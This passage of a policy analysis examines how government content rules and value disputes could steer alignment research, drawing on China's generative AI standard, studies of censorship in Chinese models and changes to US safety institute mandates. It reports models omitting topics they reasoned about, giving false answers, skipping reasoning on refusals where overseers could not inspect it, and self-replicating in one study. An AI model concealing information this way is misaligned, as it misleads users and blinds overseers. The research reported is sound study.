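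A ministry can also use steerable pluralism, because the definition doesn't say who chooses the perspective $a$. A Buddhist user might type her perspective into the conversation, while a ministry would put its own into the system prompt. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) already applies steerable pluralism to organisations that want a model to follow their own policies.

The two uses conflict when the user and the ministry ask for different perspectives. A joint project could fund research that lets users see and change the model's perspective, or research that prevents them from overriding the operator's choice. Both would appear in its budget as steerability research, but only the second would help a censor much.

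Steerability might also limit how far one government's censorship spreads. Ball and Hackemann warn that developers may apply the strictest country's rules to all their users, because a separate version for each region is expensive. Cheap steering removes this reason. It would make censorship easier within a member state but make the same restrictions less likely to reach people elsewhere.

### Whether honesty and value learning can resist capture

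Ball and Hackemann discuss the main methods for controlling output but leave open whether honesty research and value learning would be just as useful to a censor. If they would, a government would have less reason to cut them.

Honesty research is harder to misuse. If a government wants a model to deny a massacre that the model's pre-training text describes in detail, preference training can teach the denial, but only by making the model dishonest. For the model to deny the massacre honestly, the government would have to remove the evidence from the pre-training text or outweigh it with false accounts.

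So a censor could still get around a successful honesty method, but only by intervening in pre-training, the most expensive stage. If members shared pre-training, as Abecassis and colleagues propose, the censor would also have to persuade its partners.

A government could still misuse parts of honesty research. If developers train truthfulness by rewarding agreement with a list of facts, whoever writes the list decides what counts as true. Methods for finding out what a model knows could help a censor check whether it still knows about a banned subject. A model that is candid with its overseers might tell them what its users ask about.

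Value learning is easier to capture, because someone has to choose whose values the system learns. RLHF is already a simple form of value learning, since the reward model infers what labellers want from their choices. As Ball and Hackemann point out, a developer can promote an ideology without writing it down as a rule, by selecting sympathetic labellers and briefing them carefully.

Sorensen and colleagues propose a more explicit version, in which a jury scores possible answers and a welfare function combines the scores. The jury could represent a whole country or give extra weight to particular groups. They suggest this weighting for online communities where under-represented users face harassment, so that the moderation system reflects those users' views. A government could use the same technique to give its supporters extra weight.

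A hypothetical jury of ten scores two answers about the islets. "They are Korean" gets 10 points from each Korean juror and 1 from each Japanese juror. "Both countries claim them" gets 6 from everyone.

| Jury | Average for "They are Korean" | Average for "Both countries claim them" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Koreans, 1 Japanese | 9.1 | 6 |
| 5 Koreans, 5 Japanese | 5.5 | 6 |

If the system maximises the average score, it gives the Korean answer with the first jury and the neutral answer with the second. The result also depends on how the system combines the scores. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions with a parameter, $\alpha$, that ranges from 0 to infinity. At 0, the function uses the average score, and at infinity it uses the score of the least satisfied juror. The neutral answer then wins with either jury, because its lowest score is 6 and the Korean answer's lowest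 is 1.

A government that dislikes value learning could therefore fund it and choose the jury instead of cutting it. The government could get what it wants while value learning's share of the budget stayed the same or even grew, which is a problem for the skew hypothesis as a prediction about budget shares.

Capture would be harder if the system learned from what its users do. People who keep asking about a subject their government avoids show that they want to know about it. But the government could still exclude those conversations from the training data, so this protection depends on who controls the data.

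The argument also depends on what "alignment" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three aims people call alignment: doing what developers intend, meeting an external standard of conduct, and preventing very capable systems from taking over. The first serves whoever controls the developers. The second can serve a government that chooses the standard. The third is much less useful to a censor, although corrigibility raises the question of whom a system should obey. The paper argues that these aims sometimes compete, so it would be a mistake to count funding for one as funding for all three.

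### What growth in refusal training would prove

Refusal training also prevents models from helping people build weapons. If a joint project raised its spending on refusals from 10 units to 20 and used the new money to train models to refuse requests for help with pathogens and cyberattacks, the share for content control would rise, as the skew hypothesis predicts. But the cause would be a danger that all the members recognise rather than the dispute over the islets.

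An accounting line called "refusal training" can't distinguish the concentration hypothesis from the skew hypothesis. An observer would need to know what the model has to refuse and who asked for it. A growing list of prompts about pathogens would support the concentration hypothesis, while a list that fills up with questions about borders after a member complains would support the skew hypothesis.

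Ball and Hackemann could reply that the subject of the research makes little difference, because better classifiers also make censorship more effective. A method developed to catch disguised questions about viruses may also catch disguised questions about a protest, once someone supplies political examples. This is a good reason to worry about the spread of such methods, but weaker evidence that value disputes change what a project funds.

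The dual-use argument gives governments a reason not to fund this research. If developers will build robust refusal training anyway to prevent attacks, a ministry can wait for it and then supply its own list of forbidden subjects. It would have to fund research only where the general methods failed, for example if they worked badly in its language or let too many political questions through. The less it costs to adapt the methods, the less reason governments have to change the research agenda over a dispute about values.

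Ball and Hackemann also consider the objection that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models. But a ban deprives the country of everything else the model can do. Refusal training lets a government keep the model's help with medicine and programming while removing the subjects it dislikes, so this approach may appeal even to a government that could impose a ban.

Courts and constitutions in liberal democracies limit what governments can demand of AI companies, although the American government has already pressed companies to change their models' politics. In the United States, constitutional protection for speech might even cover a private company that slants its own model. A joint project would add the problem of deciding which country's courts have jurisdiction.

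### Remedies and responses

Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards would be more useful to criminals and terrorists. They discuss the libertarian reply that adults should be free to ask for whatever they like, and that nobody expects a word processor to check documents for dangerous content. On that view, jailbreaks could protect freedom, much as virtual private networks help people avoid internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann prefer oversight, competition and greater awareness.

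For oversight, they want companies to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They also want standard tests for political bias and suppressed information that work without the developer's cooperation, since the developer or its government may be the censor. Existing tests tend to cover one country or a narrow set of subjects.

Such tests would have to look for more than refusals. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a study of political censorship in Chinese models, argues that current evaluations miss how a model gets from recognising a subject to deciding what to do about it. A model that stops refusing and recites an official account instead would do better on a test that only counts refusals. Correct answers may also fail to reveal which values produced them. In one of the domains *Whose Alignment?* studied, models reached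 similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well they followed the intended decision process.

No single model can be neutral about everything, so Ball and Hackemann want people to have several competing models to choose from, as they do with newspapers. The newsletter arxiviq objects that the enormous cost of training frontier models pushes the market towards a few large companies. It also doubts that countries could agree on a test that separates legitimate moderation from censorship. It criticises the defence of jailbreaks because they help attackers as well as dissidents, but it wrongly treats that defence as Ball and Hackemann's own proposal.

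A joint project could reduce competition further. Under Forethought's ban on outside training runs, a user who suspected the joint model of bias would have no equally capable model to compare it with. Members could still steer their own copies in different directions, but if the shared model was trained on filtered text, every copy would have the same gaps.

Ball and Hackemann want the public to learn how AI systems can censor and manipulate, and researchers to think harder about misuse. They complain that ICML lets authors use a stock sentence about social impact when the implications are well established. Sorensen and colleagues did address the issue in their roadmap, but judged the potential for dual use to be minimal because the work was mostly theoretical. A better impact statement might have mentioned that government ministries could use the same methods to promote their own values.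 Ball and Hackemann cite the roadmap as part of a valuable effort to represent more people's values.

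## China's content rules, the work they require and their effect on honesty

To release its model in China, a joint project would have to follow the Chinese government's rules on what AI may tell the public. Chinese companies have worked under these rules since 2023, and their experience offers some evidence of how much work content rules create and how they affect a model's honesty.

The main law is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes its key provisions. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Before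 release, their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Companies completed this process for 238 services in 2024.

A technical standard explains how to carry out the assessment. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, wrote the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, which reports on Chinese standards for European readers, says it supports the Measures by setting a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. SAMR and SAC (2025), China's market regulator and standards administration, issued a revised version under the same title that took effect on 1 November 2025.

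### What the standard asks for

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of core socialist values, and its eight entries include terrorism, obscenity, and false and harmful information. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights such as defamation, and answers that are too inaccurate or unhelpful for services like medicine. A European regulator would recognise most of this list, but three entries in the first group mainly protect the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or damage to social stability.

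Those three entries can cover a great deal. China Media Project, a research group, examined sample test questions that their publishers marketed as a supplement to the standard. An organisation that played a key role in drafting the standard helped write the questions. They treat human-rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security.

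Developers must prepare questions and keywords covering the risks, then test the model and its training data. The main figures are the same in both versions of the standard.

| Item | Minimum size | Pass mark | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | None | Weekly |
| General test questions | 2,000 | 90% of at least 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% of 300 or more | Monthly |
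| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | It refuses at most 5% of 300 or more | Not specified |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% are acceptable | Not specified |

The minimum sizes are closer to recommendations than requirements. The 2024 version states them with the word "should", which marks a recommendation that can't affect the overall result of an assessment. The 2025 version puts them in an appendix "for reference", although it lists the 90% pass mark among the main requirements. A company could presumably defend a smaller set of questions, but it would be arguing with the regulator whose approval it needs.

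Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 press report that gives much higher figures than these minimums. It mentions 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, which is 10 to 35 times the published minimum, and 5,000 to 10,000 refusal prompts, which is 10 to 20 times the minimum. Neither version of the standard contains these higher figures. Both sets could be right if the higher one describes what officials expect or what cautious companies prepare. A company that replaced all 2,000 test questions every month would write 24,000 in a year, which is within the reported range.

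Ball and Hackemann also report that about half of the refusal prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The standard doesn't require so high a share. It requires at least 20 refusal questions on each of 17 risks, or 340 in total, so in a set of 500 the company chooses the other 160. The three risks that mainly concern threats to the state need only 60 questions. Even if the company spent all 160 of its own questions on those three risks, they would account for only 44% of the set. A share of one half would therefore reflect a larger set of questions, a broader definition of "political", or pressure from officials.

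The questions that a model must not refuse are at least as important for honesty. Their subjects include China's political system, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. A company can't pass by training its model to decline everything connected with politics, because the model would refuse too many of these questions. The model has to answer them while avoiding all 31 risks. Where an accurate answer might harm the national image, the developers have a reason to make the model leave something out or say something else.

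A rule like this would also prevent a compromise that members of a joint project might like, in which the model politely declines every question about disputed territory. A test on China's geography could easily include China's own territorial disputes.

### A developer's path to approval

A hypothetical company in Shanghai that wants to launch a general-purpose chatbot starts with the training data. Staff take a random sample from each source, such as a website, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, which mainly means any of the first 29 risks. They check again after collecting the data, then filter all of it with keywords, classifiers or manual checks. If they use foreign text, they have to combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but the standard doesn't give a ratio.

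A companion standard on training data, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, goes further. China finalised it in April 2025, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had not seen a public copy of the full final text when it published its translation of the draft. Foreign members of a joint project might have trouble finding out exactly what they had agreed to filter.

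Next, the company trains data labellers, who learn the relevant laws and must pass an assessment before they start. At least one auditor must approve every item of safety data, but the company only has to check samples from each batch of ordinary data. The company then uses the safety data to fine-tune the model. The standard also suggests using the test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Monthly updates to the questions are useful because a high score on questions the model has practised is weak evidence of how it will answer new ones.

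The 90% pass mark applies to the model's own output, before any other program processes it, so a company could put a strict filter between the model and its users and still fail. This pushes developers towards post-training, which changes the model itself. If the company later releases the weights, everyone who downloads them gets the restrictions too.

The refusal tests are probably the hardest part technically. The model has to refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions in one sample and at most 15 of the 300 in the other. Keywords are not much help, because a question about how the National People's Congress works shares many words with a request for help overthrowing it. The company needs a classifier or a model that can recognise what the user is trying to do, and building one takes real research, which falls under content control.

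After approval, the company still has to monitor what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material, and reassess the model after important updates. The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. Pan and Xu quote its report that, during a campaign from April to July 2025, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

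A rough estimate suggests that the basic checks take little work. At two minutes per answer, one person could check 1,600 answers in about 53 hours. Checking 4,000 items of training data at a minute each would take another 67 hours, bringing the total for a text-only model to three weeks. Checking 70,000 answers by hand would take one person about 2,300 hours, or a little over a year, each time the company did it. Writing the questions, labelling the data and training the classifiers would take more time, but a company with hundreds of researchers could meet the published minimums without giving up much other work.

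How far a company goes beyond the minimums is uncertain. Pan and Xu cite a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that CAC teams audited Chinese models and focused heavily on their answers about politics. A company can't know which questions the officials will ask, so it may keep improving its controls long after the model has passed the company's own tests.

### How often Chinese models refuse

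Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events that the government had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so these rates may be out of date.

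One possible explanation is that Chinese models learned from an internet that the government had already censored. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which fits this explanation, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests the Chinese models weren't simply weaker or more cautious about everything.

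ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with the Measures having increased refusals, but one model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish what caused the difference.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models by changing only one political detail of a request. Chinese models refused much more often when an activity was set in China than when it was set in a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more often when a request would help people organise than when it only expressed an opinion, even if the organising was peaceful and supported the government.

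Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. But the models were less selective than the censors and refused some criticism that wouldn't help anyone organise. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a state can learn from criticism and so has some interest in allowing it, while a company mostly sees the risk of leaving prohibited content available.

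Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, found that DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions. But both models refused most often when asked in Arabic. Some of the refusals may have come from ignorance, because the count included answers in which the model said it didn't know the person.

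*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that the American model Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek-R1, refused political content that had little malicious intent. It also found that the country in question had no effect on refusals, which conflicts with Liu and colleagues' result. Liu and colleagues' comparison is more convincing for the models they tested, because they gave each model the same request and changed only the setting. Still, the Llama result shows that political refusals are not unique to China.

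Restrictions can also affect people who live elsewhere. Fortune (2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers in Australia gave ten commercial models the same political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five with more permissive ones. American models sometimes behaved as though the restrictive countries' laws applied to users outside those countries.

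Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found that some Chinese models kept their political line even after Japanese companies retrained them. If the bridge powers shared a base model that already contained one member's restrictions, the others might not fully remove them in their own post-training.

### Answers that omit or invent

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, examined DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for omissions less obvious than a refusal. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives censored articles, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. Then they compared the reasoning with the answer, using a relevance score:

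$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{topic keywords in the answer}}{\text{topic keywords in the reasoning}} \times 100$$

If the reasoning contains four of a topic's keywords and the answer contains one, the score is 25. A score of 0 means the answer contains none of them.

DeepSeek-R1 returned an error message or a blank response for 12 topics, or 1.9%. For another 72, or 11.1%, it reasoned about the topic but then gave an answer that didn't mention it, which resulted in a relevance score of 0. Counting only the errors and blanks would have missed six of every seven cases. These cases were most common for legal institutions, politics and history, and none involved technology or the environment.

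The score is crude because an answer can discuss a topic without using its keywords, or keep a keyword and leave out the important facts. Qiu and colleagues therefore also gave the reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared its answers with R1's. On 286 topics about specific events, the word for "fact" appeared 58 times in V3's answer but not R1's, and the word for "transparency" 52 times.

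V3 has its own restrictions, so this comparison may miss some omissions. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and V3 censored about 13% of them. The two models behaved very differently even though the company had used V3 in training R1. Testing only prompts that R1 was already known to censor somewhat exaggerates the contrast.

Qiu and colleagues also see traces of propaganda in R1's answers. This evidence is weaker because it consists mainly of words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in both the Communist Party's newspaper and ordinary business writing.

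The 72 evasive answers look dishonest because the subject appeared in the model's reasoning but was left out of the answers without any acknowledgment. But Qiu and colleagues could not tell whether R1 itself left the subject out or DeepSeek's service intervened between the reasoning and the answer. If the service intervened, a test on a private copy of the model might find nothing wrong.

Some answers are false. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese met this definition, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

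That answer was a lie only if the model had learned who Liu was, which we can't tell from the answer alone. BaiChuan refused most often, but its rate of complete inaccuracy was only about 8%, so a Chinese model can refuse often without giving more false answers than American models do.

Other answers are fluent and relevant but reflect the government's view. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes this behaviour in models that process images. China Media Project saw something similar in an informal check with very few questions, when it asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and described the government's efforts to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. The third, Qwen3, recommended some programmes but also promoted government initiatives.

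The language of the question also matters. Liu and colleagues found that when the models didn't comply with a request in Chinese, they shifted from refusing outright towards deflecting. Testing them only in English would give a misleading idea of what Chinese users see.

The reasoning that exposed R1's omissions may also be missing when overseers need it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined 300 responses from a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, half of them refusals, and found that almost every refusal had empty reasoning. If a model has learned to skip its reasoning on certain subjects, researchers studying loss of control have no reasoning to inspect on those subjects.

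A government that noticed forbidden information in a model's reasoning could have developers hide the reasoning from users, while overseers could still read it. The government could instead have developers train the model to keep the forbidden subject out of its reasoning, so that nobody could see it there. This training would damage a safety tool that every member of a joint project needs, including the government that asked for the change.

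### Effects on other tasks

A model that evades questions about protests might also learn to evade questions about its own mistakes. If so, content control would harm honesty towards overseers as well as the public. The evidence on this is thin and mostly indirect.

Qiu and colleagues found no suppression on 20 baseline topics, which included terrorism and internet censorship in Iran. This suggests that R1's evasions are specific to Chinese politics, but 20 topics are too few to be sure. If the model evaded these topics as often as the sensitive ones, there would still be about a 10% chance of finding no cases among 20. Pan and Xu found a narrower gap on less sensitive questions, which supports the same interpretation. But both comparisons used questions about public affairs, and neither tested whether a model admits that it failed to finish a task.

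Mentioning a political subject in a request may affect the quality of unrelated work. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write insecure code if the prompt mentioned a subject such as Tibet, even when the coding task had nothing to do with politics. This is a reliability problem, and it is unclear whether training on political content caused it. The finding also doesn't show that the model writes worse code when the prompt contains no political subject.

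In a better test, researchers would train one copy of a model to deflect political questions and give a second copy the same amount of training on harmless material. They would then give both copies tasks that sometimes fail and compare how often each reports the failure. Comparing finished models from different companies can't isolate the effect of this training, because the companies also use different data and methods.

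### Chinese research on other dangers

Chinese laboratories and universities also study loss of control, deception and other dangers of advanced AI. In December 2024, for example, a team at Fudan University reported that two openly available models could create running copies of themselves without human help. Fudan also helped draft both versions of the content standard.

In the same month, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI safety that proposed a system for testing models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw it as evidence that leading developers in China and abroad agree on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project is sceptical, noting that ten of the 17 signatories had input into the content standard and arguing that Chinese institutions put political security first when they talk about AI safety. Digital Policy Alert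 reports that consultation on the draft standard began in May 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". A Chinese official can use it to describe both preventing a pandemic and preventing criticism of the Party. A foreign partner that agreed to fund joint research on *anquan* would need to ask which kind of work the money was for.

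China Media Project's evidence also suggests that the two kinds of work coexist. Two scientists who had input into the content standard had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and a colleague. The two kinds of work also share techniques, such as classifiers.

The standard itself gives much more attention to content. TC260's 2024 version told developers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The main requirements and list of risks in the 2025 version don't mention deception or self-replication. To follow them, a company needs at least 400 test questions on core socialist values but none on whether its model deceives its operators. The drafters may have left these subjects to other documents, so the omission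 doesn't prove that the government lost interest in them.

None of this settles whether the content rules displaced other safety research. Answering that would require counting Chinese safety papers by subject before and after August 2023, and even those counts could mislead. Companies have little reason to publish their compliance work, so the counts would understate work on content control. Interest in AI safety also grew almost everywhere after ChatGPT appeared, so Chinese research on loss of control could have grown even if the rules slowed it. Staff and computing budgets would be better evidence, but companies rarely disclose them.

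The content rules seem to have coexisted with research on catastrophic risks more than replaced it. The published minimums don't require many people, and some institutions work on both. This partly fits the concentration hypothesis, because loss of control threatens the Chinese government as much as anyone. Research on honesty towards the public is more vulnerable. Pan and Xu work at Stanford and Princeton, and Qiu and colleagues at the University of Southern California. A researcher in China could run the same tests on the same models, but publishing the results would mean printing a list of subjects the government doesn't want people to discuss.

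## American and British safety institutes whose research mandates were changed

China's content rules apply to companies that offer AI to the public. American and British law on AI contains nothing as extensive, but in 2025 both governments changed what their own AI safety institutes work on. These changes are closer to what might happen in a joint project, because each institute has a research agenda that its government can rewrite.

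Both governments created their institutes in late 2023. Meyer (2025) recalls in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that they were worried about both bias against minorities and threats to civilisation. Political parties disagree much more about bias than about whether to protect civilisation, so research on bias was probably more exposed to a change of government.

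### A new agreement for the American consortium

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. In November 2023, NIST (2023) invited companies, universities and other organisations to join a consortium that would help the institute make AI "safe and trustworthy". It wanted experts in fields including responsible AI, explainability and economic analysis. More than 280 organisations joined, and work began in January 2024. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a government laboratory and outside partners. The original agreement encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in models' output, according to *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025).

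NIST sent members a new version in early March 2025, about six weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. According to a Wired report republished by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, the list of skills expected of members no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". NIST also dropped the development of tools for tracing where content came from and labelling synthetic content, such as AI-generated images. It asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

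Some of this wording came from party politics. The 2024 Republican platform, as quoted in The National, promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". In January 2025, Trump signed an order calling for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". By March, a contract for scientists contained phrases from both documents.

Smith calls the change short-sighted and argues that research on bias is science rather than ideology. That argument is partly right. If a lending model rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than from another, anyone with the data can calculate the difference. But somebody has to decide which differences are unfair, and people with different politics will decide differently. Research on ideological bias has the same problem, since a scientist can measure whether a model's answers lean left or right only after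 choosing where the centre is.

### A new name for the institute

In February 2025, the institute seemed likely to close. Meyer describes reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, mainly probationary employees. The cuts would include most of the people at the institute. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI.

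On 3 June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he says that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. Ball and Hackemann worry that governments could use safety methods for censorship, and Lutnick made a similar accusation against the previous administration.

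The renamed institute would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and "malign foreign influence" in AI from adversary countries. Its duties also include opposing foreign regulation that the American government considers burdensome, which could make it an awkward partner in a joint project.

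Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, Carvao (2025) sees a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomes the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The institute was still tasked with testing for dangerous capabilities, which fits MacKenzie's reading, but the reasons Lutnick gave and the new work on foreign competitors fit Carvao's.

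### The order on ideological neutrality

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order about the language models that federal agencies buy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says that ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion make AI less accurate. The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives the examples of an image model that changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Pope and America's founders, and another model whose output stated that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

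Under the order, agencies may buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. A neutral model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily find them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time must pay to remove the model. The budget office can make exceptions for national security systems.

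Honesty researchers could support much of this. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, which is similar to what Ball and Hackemann recommend. The order also allows steerable models, provided the user steers them.

Officials still have to decide what counts as dogma. Trump's definition of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" into a model. If a housing official asks why banks reject mortgage applications from some racial groups more often, a truthful answer would cover the evidence for discrimination and for other causes, and say how confident researchers are. But a vendor afraid of losing its contract might train the model to avoid the subject of discrimination, in which case an order that requires truthfulness would have led to content control.

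The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities deeply concerning. The Trump administration also planned to remove references to DEI, climate change and misinformation from federal AI safety guidelines, according to WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*.

The order affects the research agenda mainly by giving companies a legal duty, since it does not fund research. To meet it, they need ways to measure political slant and training methods that reduce it. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately, but a company that sells the same model to everyone would pass the changes on to all its customers.

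### Testing Chinese models for official narratives

In the same month, the administration's AI Action Plan called for testing Chinese models' capabilities and their alignment with state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. CAISI published its first results in September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

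According to NIST's summary, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did in the political part of the test. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1, the newest DeepSeek model tested, agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore about twice that of the American models in English and at least four times in Chinese.

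TechRepublic also notes that the models' weights run locally, which suggests that the slant is part of the model. Qiu and colleagues could not rule out that DeepSeek's online service had altered the answers they studied.

In November 2025, CAISI used a larger set of questions to test Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines a model's score as the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points it agrees with per question. For example, if evaluators listed four talking points for a question, an answer that agrees with one scores 25%. Kimi averaged about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and scored very low in Spanish and Arabic. NIST warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones because the questions changed.

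NIST calls this a measure of censorship, but agreeing with a talking point is closer to what Ball and Hackemann call manipulation. A model that refuses to discuss a massacre doesn't agree with any talking points about it, so a heavily censored model could get a low score unless the evaluators count refusals separately. Frank makes the opposite complaint about tests that count only refusals. A good evaluation would report both refusals and agreement with talking points.

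The tests also involve contested values, though they look like plain measurement. Some narratives are false by any reasonable standard, so evaluators can call them inaccurate without making a political judgement. But when a narrative concerns who should govern a territory, evaluators who call an answer misleading are taking a side. All the talking points came from one government, so the tests can show that American models repeat few Chinese narratives, but not how many American narratives they repeat.

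The same method works with any government's list, much as preference training works with any labels. A Chinese ministry, for example, could use it with a list of American talking points. In a joint project, Japan and South Korea might each submit a list about the islets they both claim, and a model that explained both countries' claims could score badly on both lists.

Lutnick had an interest in the result. He used the DeepSeek evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Still, in an independent academic study, Pan and Xu found a similar gap between Chinese and American models, so the main finding is plausible for models of that period.

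Newer Chinese models may vary more. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the main areas of concern.

Ozerov is open about the standpoint behind the test. He counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or favours government authority. This lets readers who don't share that perspective discount the results. However, the definition counts agreement with an official position as leaning towards China even when the position is correct. CAISI avoids this problem by looking for narratives that are also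 inaccurate.

### The consortium returns

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed its consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. Three work on draft standards for testing AI, tools for assessing its risks, and gaps in the science of evaluation. Another writes templates for documenting models and data. The other two cover chemical and biological security and the weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis. In the official notice, NIST (2026) cites the AI Action Plan and an earlier Trump order as reasons for the new scope.

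NIST described the chemical and biological group as "restarting", so even work on dangers that both parties recognise had stopped for a time. NIST's July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs* said that the consortium's activities as a whole would "resume in earnest" in August.

Misinformation also returned as a research topic in the group on intelligence analysis. That group works with IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. It studies misinformation, faulty reasoning and leaks of sensitive information so that analysts can use language models with confidence. The government thus remained interested in accurate models for its own staff after removing work that would have helped the public recognise synthetic content.

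Ideological bias does not appear in the public descriptions of the task groups or in the list of expertise that NIST wants from new members, which it updated in October 2026. The March 2025 request may remain in the members' agreement, but no task group seems to focus mainly on it.

| Line of work | Original consortium | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
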